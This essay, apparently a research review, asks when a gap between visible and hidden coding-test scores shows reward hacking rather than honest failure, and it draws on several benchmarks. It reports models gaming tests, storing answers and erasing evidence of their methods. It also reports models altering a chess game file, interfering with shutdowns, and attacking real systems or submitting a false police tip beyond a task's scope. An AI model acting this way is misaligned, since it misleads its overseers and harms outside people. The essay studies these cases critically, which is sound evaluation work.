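Zhao and colleagues report only one check on the tests' fairness, which is that each reference solution passes both suites. This proves only that the tests can be satisfied. Otherwise, the paper relies on the tests' design. Its appendix on limitations repeats that the hidden tests are "designed to introduce no requirements beyond the task specification" and warns that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, but it doesn't discuss the opposite error, a large gap caused by unfair tests. No appendix describes anyone comparing the tests with the specifications. Nor does any describe having an engineer who hadn't seen the tests build a program from the text, as the makers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 did for their repaired tasks.

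The claim is still plausible for many of the tests. Anyone who knows SQL expects to join and group in one query, and the specifications include a warning that people will use the features together. Many of the tasks also involve rebuilding well-documented software, such as the version-control program Git, so public documentation can supply details missing from the task.

The task of building a C compiler is less reassuring. Its 46 visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions. Of its 299 hidden tests, 88 combine such features, and 150 come from a public collection used to test GCC, a widely used C compiler. The other 61 check a separate requirement, that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. A builder might infer this requirement because compilers normally report errors, but for most errors of this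 kind, the C standard requires only a report and allows the compiler to compile the program anyway. Unless the task's specification says that the compiler must refuse invalid programs, one that printed a warning and compiled them could follow the standard and still fail the tests.

These 61 tests also produced a gap for Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using the GCC collection as its tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it wrongly accepted. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided development. A simpler explanation is that the developers tested only valid programs and overlooked invalid ones. They had never used SpecBench, so they can't have tailored the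 compiler to its visible tests. An honest builder starting from scratch might well have a larger gap, because half of the hidden tests came from the collection that this compiler already passed.

### What the results can mean

Nearly every agent in the study passed almost all the visible tests, so for them the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is almost equal to the hidden failure rate. Anything that makes their programs fail hidden tests will therefore look like reward hacking.

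The gap grows with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those over 25,000. However, size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of visible tests. That gives an agent more room to neglect what the tests don't check, but it also gives an honest agent more chances to make mistakes. A longer specification probably leaves more choices open too, and even small chances of a mismatch add up, so one would expect the trend with or without gaming.

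Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues write that less capable models "tend to reward hack more". Weaker models may cheat more often because they can't solve the task honestly, but they also write worse programs, and that alone would produce the same trend.

Another experiment gives better evidence about causes. Zhao and colleagues added combination tests to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. The average gap on the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, or about one of the database's 11 hidden tests. On the C compiler, however, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. If a gap closes once the agent can see what the tests require, the agent was able to do the work but either hadn't realized it was necessary or hadn't bothered. If the gap stays open, inability is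 more likely. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the combinations are "genuinely difficult to implement" on the tasks where the gap barely changed, so by their own account, part of what they call the reward hacking gap is difficulty.

### Stored answers and unconnected features

The clearest exploit in the study came from Codex on the compiler task. It ran the visible test programs through GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looks up each program in the table and produces code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

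The SQL database that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. It has separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each part works by itself. But when a query joins a table of employees to a table of departments, then groups by department, the grouping code can't find the column that the join brought in. Zhao and colleagues write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking". They inspected programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more programs had features that didn't work together or failed on unusual inputs.

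| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with unconnected features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Unfinished but genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |

The last program in the table came from the same run as the first. Codex had written 7,900 lines of a real compiler before it wrote the lookup table. Codex is responsible for writing this exploit, but the search program that managed the run selected it, because it automatically kept whichever version did best on the visible tests. The real compiler has a positive gap even though Zhao and colleagues call it genuine. Compilers that didn't work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both suites.

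At least four things can produce a gap, illustrated here with a compiler.

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The program stores the answers to the visible tests | The stored answers are in the code |
| Inability | The builder tries to support pointers inside loops and gets it wrong | The failures continue after the builder sees the hidden tests |
| Misreading | The builder thinks that only valid programs matter, but the specification says otherwise | The code consistently follows a mistaken reading |
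| Unavailable requirement | A test expects an error message with wording that appears nowhere | Neither the specification nor common practice supplies the wording |

The gap can't be used to separate these causes, because a failed test lowers the hidden pass rate by the same amount whatever the reason. Results for individual tests are more useful. A fall from 97% on single features to zero on combinations is nearly conclusive evidence of reward hacking, since a real compiler that handled almost every feature separately would get at least a few combinations right. A cluster of failures on invalid programs suggests that the builder never considered them, but someone has to read the specification to find out whether the builder overlooked a clear instruction or had none to follow.

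*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) raises the related problem that evaluations like SpecBench put honest failures and deliberate stops in the same category. For example, a database might display "not supported" when a query groups the results of a join. It would fail the same hidden test as a database that returns wrong totals, even though its message warns the user.

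### The case for the gap

Zhao and colleagues could reply that reward hacking doesn't require intent. Their measure is based on a mathematical definition by Skalse and colleagues, which concerns a proxy that diverges from the true objective, regardless of what the agent was trying to do. By that standard, the SQL database is a fair example because it has a perfect score on tests that are supposed to indicate a working database, but it doesn't work. A company deciding whether to use the program needs to know this, whatever the cause.

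The SQL results also support a stronger version of this defense. When the visible tests included combinations, agents got most of them right, so inability explains little of the original gap. The agents could probably also have inferred the requirement, because joining and grouping in one query is ordinary SQL. The best explanation is that they stopped once the visible tests passed, which can be seen as a result of working toward a score whether or not it was deliberate. This is only one task with 11 hidden tests, but it shows that a gap can reflect how agents work.

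This is a good defense of Δ as a measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality. The defense works only if the hidden tests are fair, because a program can fail a test of incidental behavior and still do what its users need. It also doesn't justify saying that agents game the tests, which is a claim about how the agents behaved.

The size of the gap between an agent's visible and hidden scores is some evidence of whether it cheated. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents prediction tasks in which a shortcut raised the visible score but was useless on hidden data. In one task, the correct answers were random coin flips, so no honest method could reliably do better than 50%. Two language models judged whether each agent had cheated. The median gap was 25 points for runs judged to be reward hacking and half a point for the rest. However, 69% of the runs judged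 honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data. Because runs judged honest outnumbered hacked ones by about five to one, about 79% of the runs with a positive gap in this task were honest by the judges' own standard. The judges could see the hidden scores, so the link between large gaps and hacking is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges.

Their visible and hidden data are also equally hard for a program that doesn't use the shortcut, so such a program should score about the same on both. SpecBench's hidden tests are harder than its visible ones by design, so even honest builders will normally score somewhat lower on them. Zhao and colleagues have no baseline that shows how much lower.

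In some settings, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones does prove gaming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57, along with the file that checked the answer. The visible test covers everything the puzzle requires, so a model can pass with a wrong answer only by changing the test or the puzzle. For ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each, Khalifa and colleagues did not rely on this inference, stating that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking".

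Two of their example programs pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, but only the first is an exploit. For that one, a model had to write a function called `sum_squares`, and the visible tests gave the answers for [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 9]. The program returns those two answers for those two lists and 0 for everything else. The second program is meant to solve a puzzle about lowering and rearranging numbers, in which the list must end up starting with 1. It uses a sensible general method but never sets the first number to 1. Every list in the visible tests already contains a 1, so the mistake shows up only in the hidden tests.

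An earlier version of Zhao and colleagues' study, reprinted in an appendix, shows how much the gap can mislead when the two tests measure different things. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The researchers counted reward hacking whenever a program ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a full AI model, and they found it in 73.8% of cases. But if a program takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed would shorten training by only 1%. Ordinary variation in timing could hide that gain, and a genuine improvement would then count as reward hacking.

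### From a failure to a probability

How strongly a failure suggests hacking depends on how often honest builders fail too. Let h be the share of runs that hack, f the share of hacking runs that fail the hidden tests, and g the share of honest runs that fail them. Bayes' rule gives

P(hacking | failure) = hf / (hf + (1 − h)g)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of runs involve reward hacking and 95% of those fail, while 32% of honest runs fail. Suppose also that unstated requirements cause just over half of the honest failures, so that removing those requirements would reduce the honest failure rate to 15%. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 runs.

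| | With unstated requirements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking runs that fail | 95 | 95 |
| Honest runs that fail | 288 | 135 |
| All failures | 383 | 230 |
| Share of failures caused by hacking | 25% | 41% |

Hacking runs almost always fail, but three-quarters of the failures in the original set come from honest runs, because honest runs are nine times as common. With fairer tests, a failure is much stronger evidence of hacking, but most failures still come from honest runs. At these rates of hacking, a failure would be more likely to come from a hacking run only if honest runs failed less than about 10.6% of the time.

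A pass is much stronger evidence. In the original set, 612 honest runs and 5 hacking runs pass, so fewer than 1% of the passes come from hacking. This assumes that hidden tests catch 95% of hacks.

The size of the improvement from 25% to 41% depends on how many tests are unfair. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found that the share of unfair tests can be large, but the audit didn't cover SpecBench.

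### When faulty tests cause hacking

The calculation also assumes that removing unstated requirements leaves the rate of hacking unchanged. That is reasonable if the fault is only in the hidden tests, since the agent never sees them. But a fault that also affects the visible tests can leave an agent with no honest way to pass them.

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found problems of this kind in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They gave agents 154 hard problems and up to ten minutes for each. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back a random 30%, up to ten tests per problem. Nine of the problems were faulty, either because the tests rejected valid answers or because some test cases broke the problem's own rules. One problem asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For one input, every pair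 (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass without copying that answer into its program.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 14 runs, the program passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven of these programs as reward hacking and three as heuristics, which work on many inputs but don't solve the problem. The other four were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test. Three used a correct method that was too slow, and one missed an unusual case.

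Five of the seven hacks came from the nine faulty problems. On the 145 sound problems, only two of the nine runs that failed just the hidden tests were hacks. Leaving out the faulty problems reduced the share of these failures due to hacking from 50% to 22%, whereas the calculation predicts an increase. The numbers are too small to give reliable rates, but a later experiment found the same pattern. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight newer models on nine faulty problems from this set. The models hacked in 23.6% of 360 runs on these problems, but almost never on nine sound problems. Gomez had selected models that hacked in at least 8% of runs on the faulty problems, so 23.6% overstates the rate for models in general, but this selection does not as easily explain the difference between faulty and sound problems.

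If repairing the tests in the earlier example reduced hacking from 10% of runs to 2% and honest failures to 15%, only about 12% of the remaining failures would come from hacking. A benchmark's makers can't assume that the failures left after a repair are mostly misconduct.

It is also debatable whether copying an answer like (20250126, 1) is hacking. Gabor and colleagues count it as hacking, but they concede that it could reasonably be considered benign if the rest of the program is correct. The agent has given a valid answer and followed the only available evidence of which valid answer the author wants.

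### Reading the program instead

Gabor and colleagues also asked language models to judge each program from the problem statement and the code. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program as a hack and missed no known hack. It was always right when it judged a program that failed only hidden tests to be legitimate. Adding the hidden tests to the judge's verdicts improved the results only minimally.

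The hidden tests wrongly flagged the four honest programs and missed three heuristic programs by Claude Code, which passed every test because the test cases were poorly distributed. They also can't identify an unsuccessful hack, because the expected sign of a hack is a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. In some runs, Claude Code stored the answers to a few visible tests but still failed other visible tests.

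A judge that reads code has an advantage when a specification is incomplete, because it looks for signs such as stored answers, which are in the program whether or not the tests are fair. It can still go wrong on faulty problems, as when GPT-5 missed two hacks where the agent had deliberately matched an incorrect test case. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the code may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

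These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. People reviewed mainly the programs that at least one method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would usually have gone uncounted. The sound problems also had only a handful of known hacks, and contest programs are short. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers found judges much less accurate on SWE-bench tasks, and a judge would have even more to read in a 30,000-line database. For programs of that size, hidden tests can still help by showing which ones to examine more closely. Apart from heuristics, the only hack on the sound problems that passed all the hidden tests was a run in which Gemini edited the test script but submitted a correct program.

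### A running program as the specification

Another way to reduce honest failures from unclear wording is to replace most of the wording with a working program. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, gave agents the source code of a working data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of parts for web pages. The agents had to reproduce the table's behavior as a library of reusable parts, moving it from one programming framework, React, to another, Angular. Where the written instructions were unclear, the original program was correct by definition, including any bugs. An agent could therefore run the original to find out what any test of the table's behavior required.

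The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times in total with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the 222 tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Six of those twelve runs included a warning to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviors, or 15% to 33%. Unclear wording can't explain much of this, and the agents had no test score to pursue. Their own tests mostly checked small pieces of code and didn't use the table in a browser as a user would. So agents can fail many hidden tests without reward hacking, even when the specification is nearly complete.

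With the tests available, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222. In the remaining run, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161. These agents also received a browsable demonstration of the original table, so the tests may not fully explain the higher scores.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the programs used the library the task required. The tests run on a demonstration page, which is supposed to use the library's parts. In seven of the twelve runs, the agent had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or resizing columns, directly into that page, and the library's own version was either missing or unused. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in two programs with perfect scores. Claude's program then failed 12 of the 29 resizing tests, while GPT-5.5's still passed all 29 because its library had never done the resizing.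 Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file with no library.

The instructions stated the requirement that the programs failed to meet. They explicitly asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demonstration. The tests didn't detect this failure because they checked only how the page behaved. Comparing pass rates wouldn't have revealed it either, since the programs behaved correctly. Making the required behavior clear removes one innocent explanation for failed tests, but a program that passes may still violate other parts of the specification.

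Ma and colleagues say the agent was "not cheating" and distinguish its behavior from reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agent didn't exploit a flaw in them. They later consider whether the behavior was a failure of integrity or of competence, and find evidence for both. They use the term "reward hacking" in almost the opposite way from Zhao and colleagues, who include in their measure of it a database that they say involved no deliberate hacking. Ma and colleagues don't apply the term to programs that scored nearly full marks while disregarding an explicit instruction.

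## Telling a misreading from deliberate misconduct

A test result or a working program can show that an agent departed from what the author wanted, but this alone does not establish misconduct. Calling the departure misconduct is fair only if the agent could find the requirement in the specification or infer it, recognized that its action broke the requirement, and was able to meet it.

Each condition rules out an innocent explanation. If the requirement was unavailable, the fault lies with whoever wrote the task. If the agent could have known the requirement but didn't recognize it, it made a mistake. If it knew the requirement but couldn't meet it, it lacked skill. Lack of skill is only a partial excuse, because an agent that can't do a task can usually report that. Codex may have been unable to finish a real compiler in the SpecBench task, but that didn't force it to write a table of stored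 answers.

Recognition is the hardest condition to establish. It requires only that information about the requirement entered into the agent's decision, not that the agent was conscious or malicious. Researchers have to infer recognition from what the agent wrote before acting, from any attempt to hide what it did, or from how it behaves when they change the instructions.

An agent's openness about departing from a specification also matters. Some of the navigation programmers in NASA's experiment departed from a specification because they thought part of it was illogical. An agent that does this and tells the user has disagreed with an instruction, and the user can overrule it. But the user won't know there is anything to overrule if the agent presents the result as what they ordered.

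### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tried to build these conditions into the task. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the visible tests to contradict the text. One problem asks how many numbers in a range are divisible by k and have equally many odd and even digits. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two (12 and 18), but the test in the *one-off* version requires 3. In the *conflicting* version of a task, the original test stays and a second test requires a different answer for the same input. A program that follows the text fails either version, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

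The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told not to modify them. If a test contradicted the described behavior, they were supposed to stop and explain rather than write code around it. GPT-5 still cheated to pass 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe current ones.

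Some of the methods are good evidence that the models recognized a problem with the tests. One program counted how often the tests had called it so that it could give a different answer the second time. It is hard to write such a program without noticing that the tests require two different answers to the same question. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

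The prompt's wording made a large difference on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. With the strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of them and o3 on 33%. Both models cheated on more than 85% when the prompt told them to follow the specification and pass all the tests. They did so even when the prompt didn't mention passing the tests, so that phrase alone doesn't explain the cheating. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

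An agent with the loosest prompt has a partial defense against a charge of misconduct. Visible tests are part of the specification, so when they conflict with the description, the specification contradicts itself, and the prompt requires the agent to satisfy both. Programmers often trust tests more than an old description, because they run the tests every day and may not have reread the description for years. But in the one-off problem about digits, the other tests still fit the described rule, so the odd one is probably a typing error. In a conflicting task, no user could want a function that returns two different answers for the same input. The strict instructions also remove any doubt about priority by requiring the agent to stop.

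However, stopping was harder than the instructions implied. The main set-up made agents complete a fixed number of turns and reported their failed tests back to them. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by requesting human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by the two OpenAI models therefore depended on having no proper way to end the run early, which weakens the case that they were trying to pass by any means. They could still have kept submitting programs that followed the specification and failed the tests, so the set-up doesn't excuse the cheating.

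It may also be wrong to count every pass as cheating. The researchers checked the altered SWE-bench tests by confirming that the original fix failed them, but this doesn't show that the tests contradict the bug reports. The report about Django's date menus doesn't mention the string "0-0-0", so a test requiring a different string wouldn't contradict it, and an agent that read the test and returned the required string would have done nothing wrong. Some of the one-off passes may be legitimate for this reason.

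One of the paper's examples of a conflicting task may have an honest solution. The task is to make an error message name a missing attribute instead of the property that tried to use it. One test checks that the message contains the attribute's name, and the added test checks that it contains the property's name. A message that mentions both names would pass both tests, and a user might find it more helpful.

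### Asking the model what the user wanted

METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, describes a more direct way to investigate whether a model recognizes that it is departing from the user's intention in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). One task required o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found and returned the correct answer the grader had already computed, and interfered with the timing. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

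These answers are good evidence that o3 could identify the requirement from the task. They are weaker evidence that o3 recognized the violation while working, because the question itself draws attention to the problem. Since all ten answers are about one plan, they show that o3's judgment of that plan was stable, but they are not ten independent confirmations.

A confession proves more if the model rarely confesses after honest work. Suppose it answers "no" after 90% of its hacks. If it also answers "no" after 5% of honest runs, that answer is 18 times as likely after a hack as after honest work, but if it does so after 60% of honest runs, the answer is only 1.5 times as likely. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks did match the user's intention, so it doesn't simply confess whenever someone asks. Those answers are hard to interpret, because o3 may have misunderstood the task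 or made an excuse for itself.

The program that o3 wrote is better evidence than its later answers. A comment in the code describes the program as a solution "for the Kaggle scorer" that returns the grader's answer if it can find one. Otherwise, the program runs a real calculation. It therefore behaves differently when a grader is present, and o3 explained this in the comment before anyone questioned it. The real calculation suggests that o3 could do the task, though perhaps not as fast as it wanted.

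METR had tested its tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. It paid human participants for high scores, yet it knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. That supports the view that a competent reader could tell what the tasks allowed. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat that they occasionally used, such as starting the clock late.

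Clearer instructions helped little when METR tested o3 on a task about speeding up a training program. METR tried four additions to the prompt, with 20 runs for each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research. Twenty runs are too few to detect a small effect, but one as large as GPT-5's fall from over 85% to 1% would probably have shown up. The two results may differ because of the models or the wording of the prompts. An agent told "don't cheat" has to decide whether its plan is cheating, whereas the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* described the exact situation and specified what to do.

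METR left one task out of its list of hacks because it couldn't tell whether the models knew they were breaking the rules. The instructions explicitly allowed only a few mathematical operations, but models often used forbidden ones and scored highly. The models may have learned that breaking such rules is rewarded, or they may have forgotten this one during a long task.

An interview can be unnecessary when an agent has concealed what it did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later test by METR in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software. It ignored the instructions and added code that erased the evidence of how it had reached its result. An agent has little reason to hide a method that it thinks the user permits. Even if the software couldn't do the job, that wouldn't excuse hiding the evidence, since the model could have reported the problem.

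### Does "win" permit altering the game?

Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI agents, told models to win against a strong chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some altered the record of the game instead of winning by legal moves. The instruction didn't forbid this, so people disputed whether the models had cheated or taken a permitted route to the goal.

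Any competent reader can infer that winning at chess ordinarily means winning by the rules. But someone who faces an almost unbeatable opponent and has control of the computer may reasonably wonder whether the exercise is a security puzzle, where the goal is to find a way around the game. METR raises the same possibility about some of its own tasks. The requirement to play fairly could therefore be inferred, but it was less obvious than it would be in a chess club.

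In one run, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that the task was to win against the chess engine, not necessarily to win fairly. The model had noticed both readings and chosen the convenient one. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that fair play never occurred to it, but doesn't show that it expected the user to object. The model probably couldn't have won with legal moves, but it could have kept playing by the rules and lost.

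An instruction to use only legal moves would remove most of this doubt. When other researchers adapted the chess task, one of METR's tasks, and a test of shutdown instructions, o3 often cheated even when they told it not to, and far more often than the other models they tried. The runs with that instruction are stronger evidence of misconduct than the original game because the rule was explicit.

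### A shutdown instruction that conflicts with the task

Palisade also gave models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish. In some runs, o3 did so even though Palisade had told it beforehand to allow a shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models valued their own survival.

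In July 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler explanation. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs for each version, and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would trigger the shutdown.

| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
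|---|---|
| Solve the problems | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with the shutdown taking priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down afterwards | 100% |

The last two rows are the best evidence against a survival drive. If Gemini had been trying to preserve itself, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, and finishing the problems should not have made it willing to shut down. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when the instructions made the priority clear.

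The 7% and 84% overstate the resistance, since the strict measure counts a model as non-compliant even if it only saved its answers or looked through some files. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests confusion. In 89% of the runs where it had permission to let the computer shut down but didn't comply at once, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

Palisade replied that it had never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and agreed that the resistance came largely from a drive to complete the task. But its own attempts to state the priority clearly had not eliminated resistance in every model. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their set-up and found it worked less well than their own. Palisade also argued that researchers who search hard enough will find wording that removes almost any behavior. A rate of zero under one prompt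 therefore shows that the behavior can be prevented, but not how often it would occur under other prompts that users might write.

The two sides agree about much of the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the models did anything wrong. Without an instruction about shutdowns, a model had little basis for deciding whether to allow one. The advance instruction made the requirement explicit, and an exception for a special case normally overrides a general order. An employee told to finish the accounts, but to leave the building if the fire alarm rings, leaves when it rings even if the accounts are unfinished. A model that disabled the shutdown after such an instruction violated an explicit requirement, whether or not self-preservation was the motive.

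Recognition remains uncertain in the runs where Gemini interpreted the message as a puzzle. The increase from 84% to 100% doesn't resolve this, because the clearer wording may have corrected a misunderstanding, or Gemini may have understood the first version and given it too little weight.

### Restrictions that nobody wrote down

Some of the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also happened without explicit rules in place. The paper describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

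The owner of the data has announced the fee, so a model needs no separate instruction to know that it shouldn't take the data without paying. The limits on the fetching tool are harder to classify. Shortening a rejected address is an ordinary repair if a bug caused the rejection, but evasion if someone blocked the site on purpose. An agent that gets around a barrier must have noticed it, but may not have known why it was there.

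The clearest example of an unwritten rule involves Claude Haiku 4.5, whose job was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, 2026, it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

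The model has a partial defense in Grice's maxim of quantity. An author who lists so many forbidden actions would probably have included submitting forms if that were forbidden too, so submitting a form was not misconduct in itself. But the tip described seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Nobody should need a written rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, so the model could have inferred the rule and easily followed it by choosing another task. It is less certain that the model recognized the problem. It may have treated the text as sample data for an exercise, which would make this a serious mistake but not a deliberate deception.

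*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms on a government website "instead of stopping before submission". If the model had been instructed to stop there, this was a clearer breach than the police tip, even though the content of the forms may have been less harmful.

A model that goes beyond the "intended" scope of a task may have misread the scope or deliberately ignored it. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the "intended scope" of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the exercise, had deliberately enabled internet access, so using the internet was not in itself a violation. The model is at fault for exceeding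 the scope the evaluators had in mind only as far as it could have known what that scope was. But a competent reader could infer that people outside the exercise had not agreed to be targets.

### Ambiguity as an excuse

A builder isn't at fault for choosing one of the reasonable readings of a genuinely ambiguous specification. Given "Remove duplicates from the list" and [1, 2, 2, 3], a builder could reasonably return either [1, 2, 3] or [1, 3]. An empty list contains no duplicates either, but no competent reader would think that the author wanted one. Similarly, an agent told to make the tests pass can't defend deleting them by pointing out that none of them now fails.

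A misreading is harder to tell from misconduct when the agent gives a plausible reason. One task in *ImpossibleBench* was to make Django's database connection use new setting names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the old name to take precedence when a user supplied both. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility". That is a good reason to keep accepting the old names, but not to prefer them, because preferring them defeats the purpose of the change. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

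An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, was checking the work for cheating and accepted the explanation. A persuasive explanation can therefore mislead a reviewer as well as excuse the agent. Overall, the checking models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks.

During cybersecurity exercises, several Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The prompts also never stated which systems were in scope. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

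Three experiments cast doubt on Claude Mythos 5's explanation. It had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But when the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the system was real, then let the model continue from there. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned later, it was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that outsiders wouldn't see its answers.

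Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The second condition is hard to apply here because the model may never have concluded outright that its target was real, and measurements of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from what it represented internally. But accepting the stated belief as an excuse would also excuse any agent that explains away unwelcome evidence. Criminal courts have the same problem with people who avoid learning an inconvenient fact, and often treat them as if they had known it. The main evidence of misconduct in this case is the edited records, in which the model acknowledged the risk to real people and still went ahead.

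Claude Opus 4.7 responded differently. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it could reach the company from the exercise and the company shared the fictional target's name. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Its mistaken belief about permission seems to have influenced its actions. This makes a misreading more plausible, though a reckless one, since the model almost never checked that belief.

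The comparison suggests that when an agent explains its conduct by a belief, researchers can test the explanation by making the belief plainly false and seeing whether the conduct changes. They need to do this many times, because one run can mislead. A third model in the incidents, which Anthropic used only for internal research, stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns. The original run alone looked like an honest misunderstanding that the model had corrected.

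## Ways to make hidden-test evaluations fair, and their costs

Many disputes about what an agent believed would never arise if hidden tests required only what the agent could have known. When a test requires something the specification doesn't settle, the task's author can add the missing sentence to the specification, loosen the test, or replace it with another kind of check. Any of these repairs can go wrong, and the more thorough ones take a lot of expert time or make the task less like ordinary work.

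### Rewriting the specification to match the tests

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta, keeps the tests unchanged and fits the specifications to them. Its tasks come from the histories of 140 Python projects whose developers had changed code and tests together. For each change, a language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, read the new tests and wrote a specification. Its instructions were to treat the tests as "the source of truth", describe the behavior they require, "nothing more, nothing less", and name the functions they call. A builder should therefore never have to guess a name like pylint's `get_annotation`.

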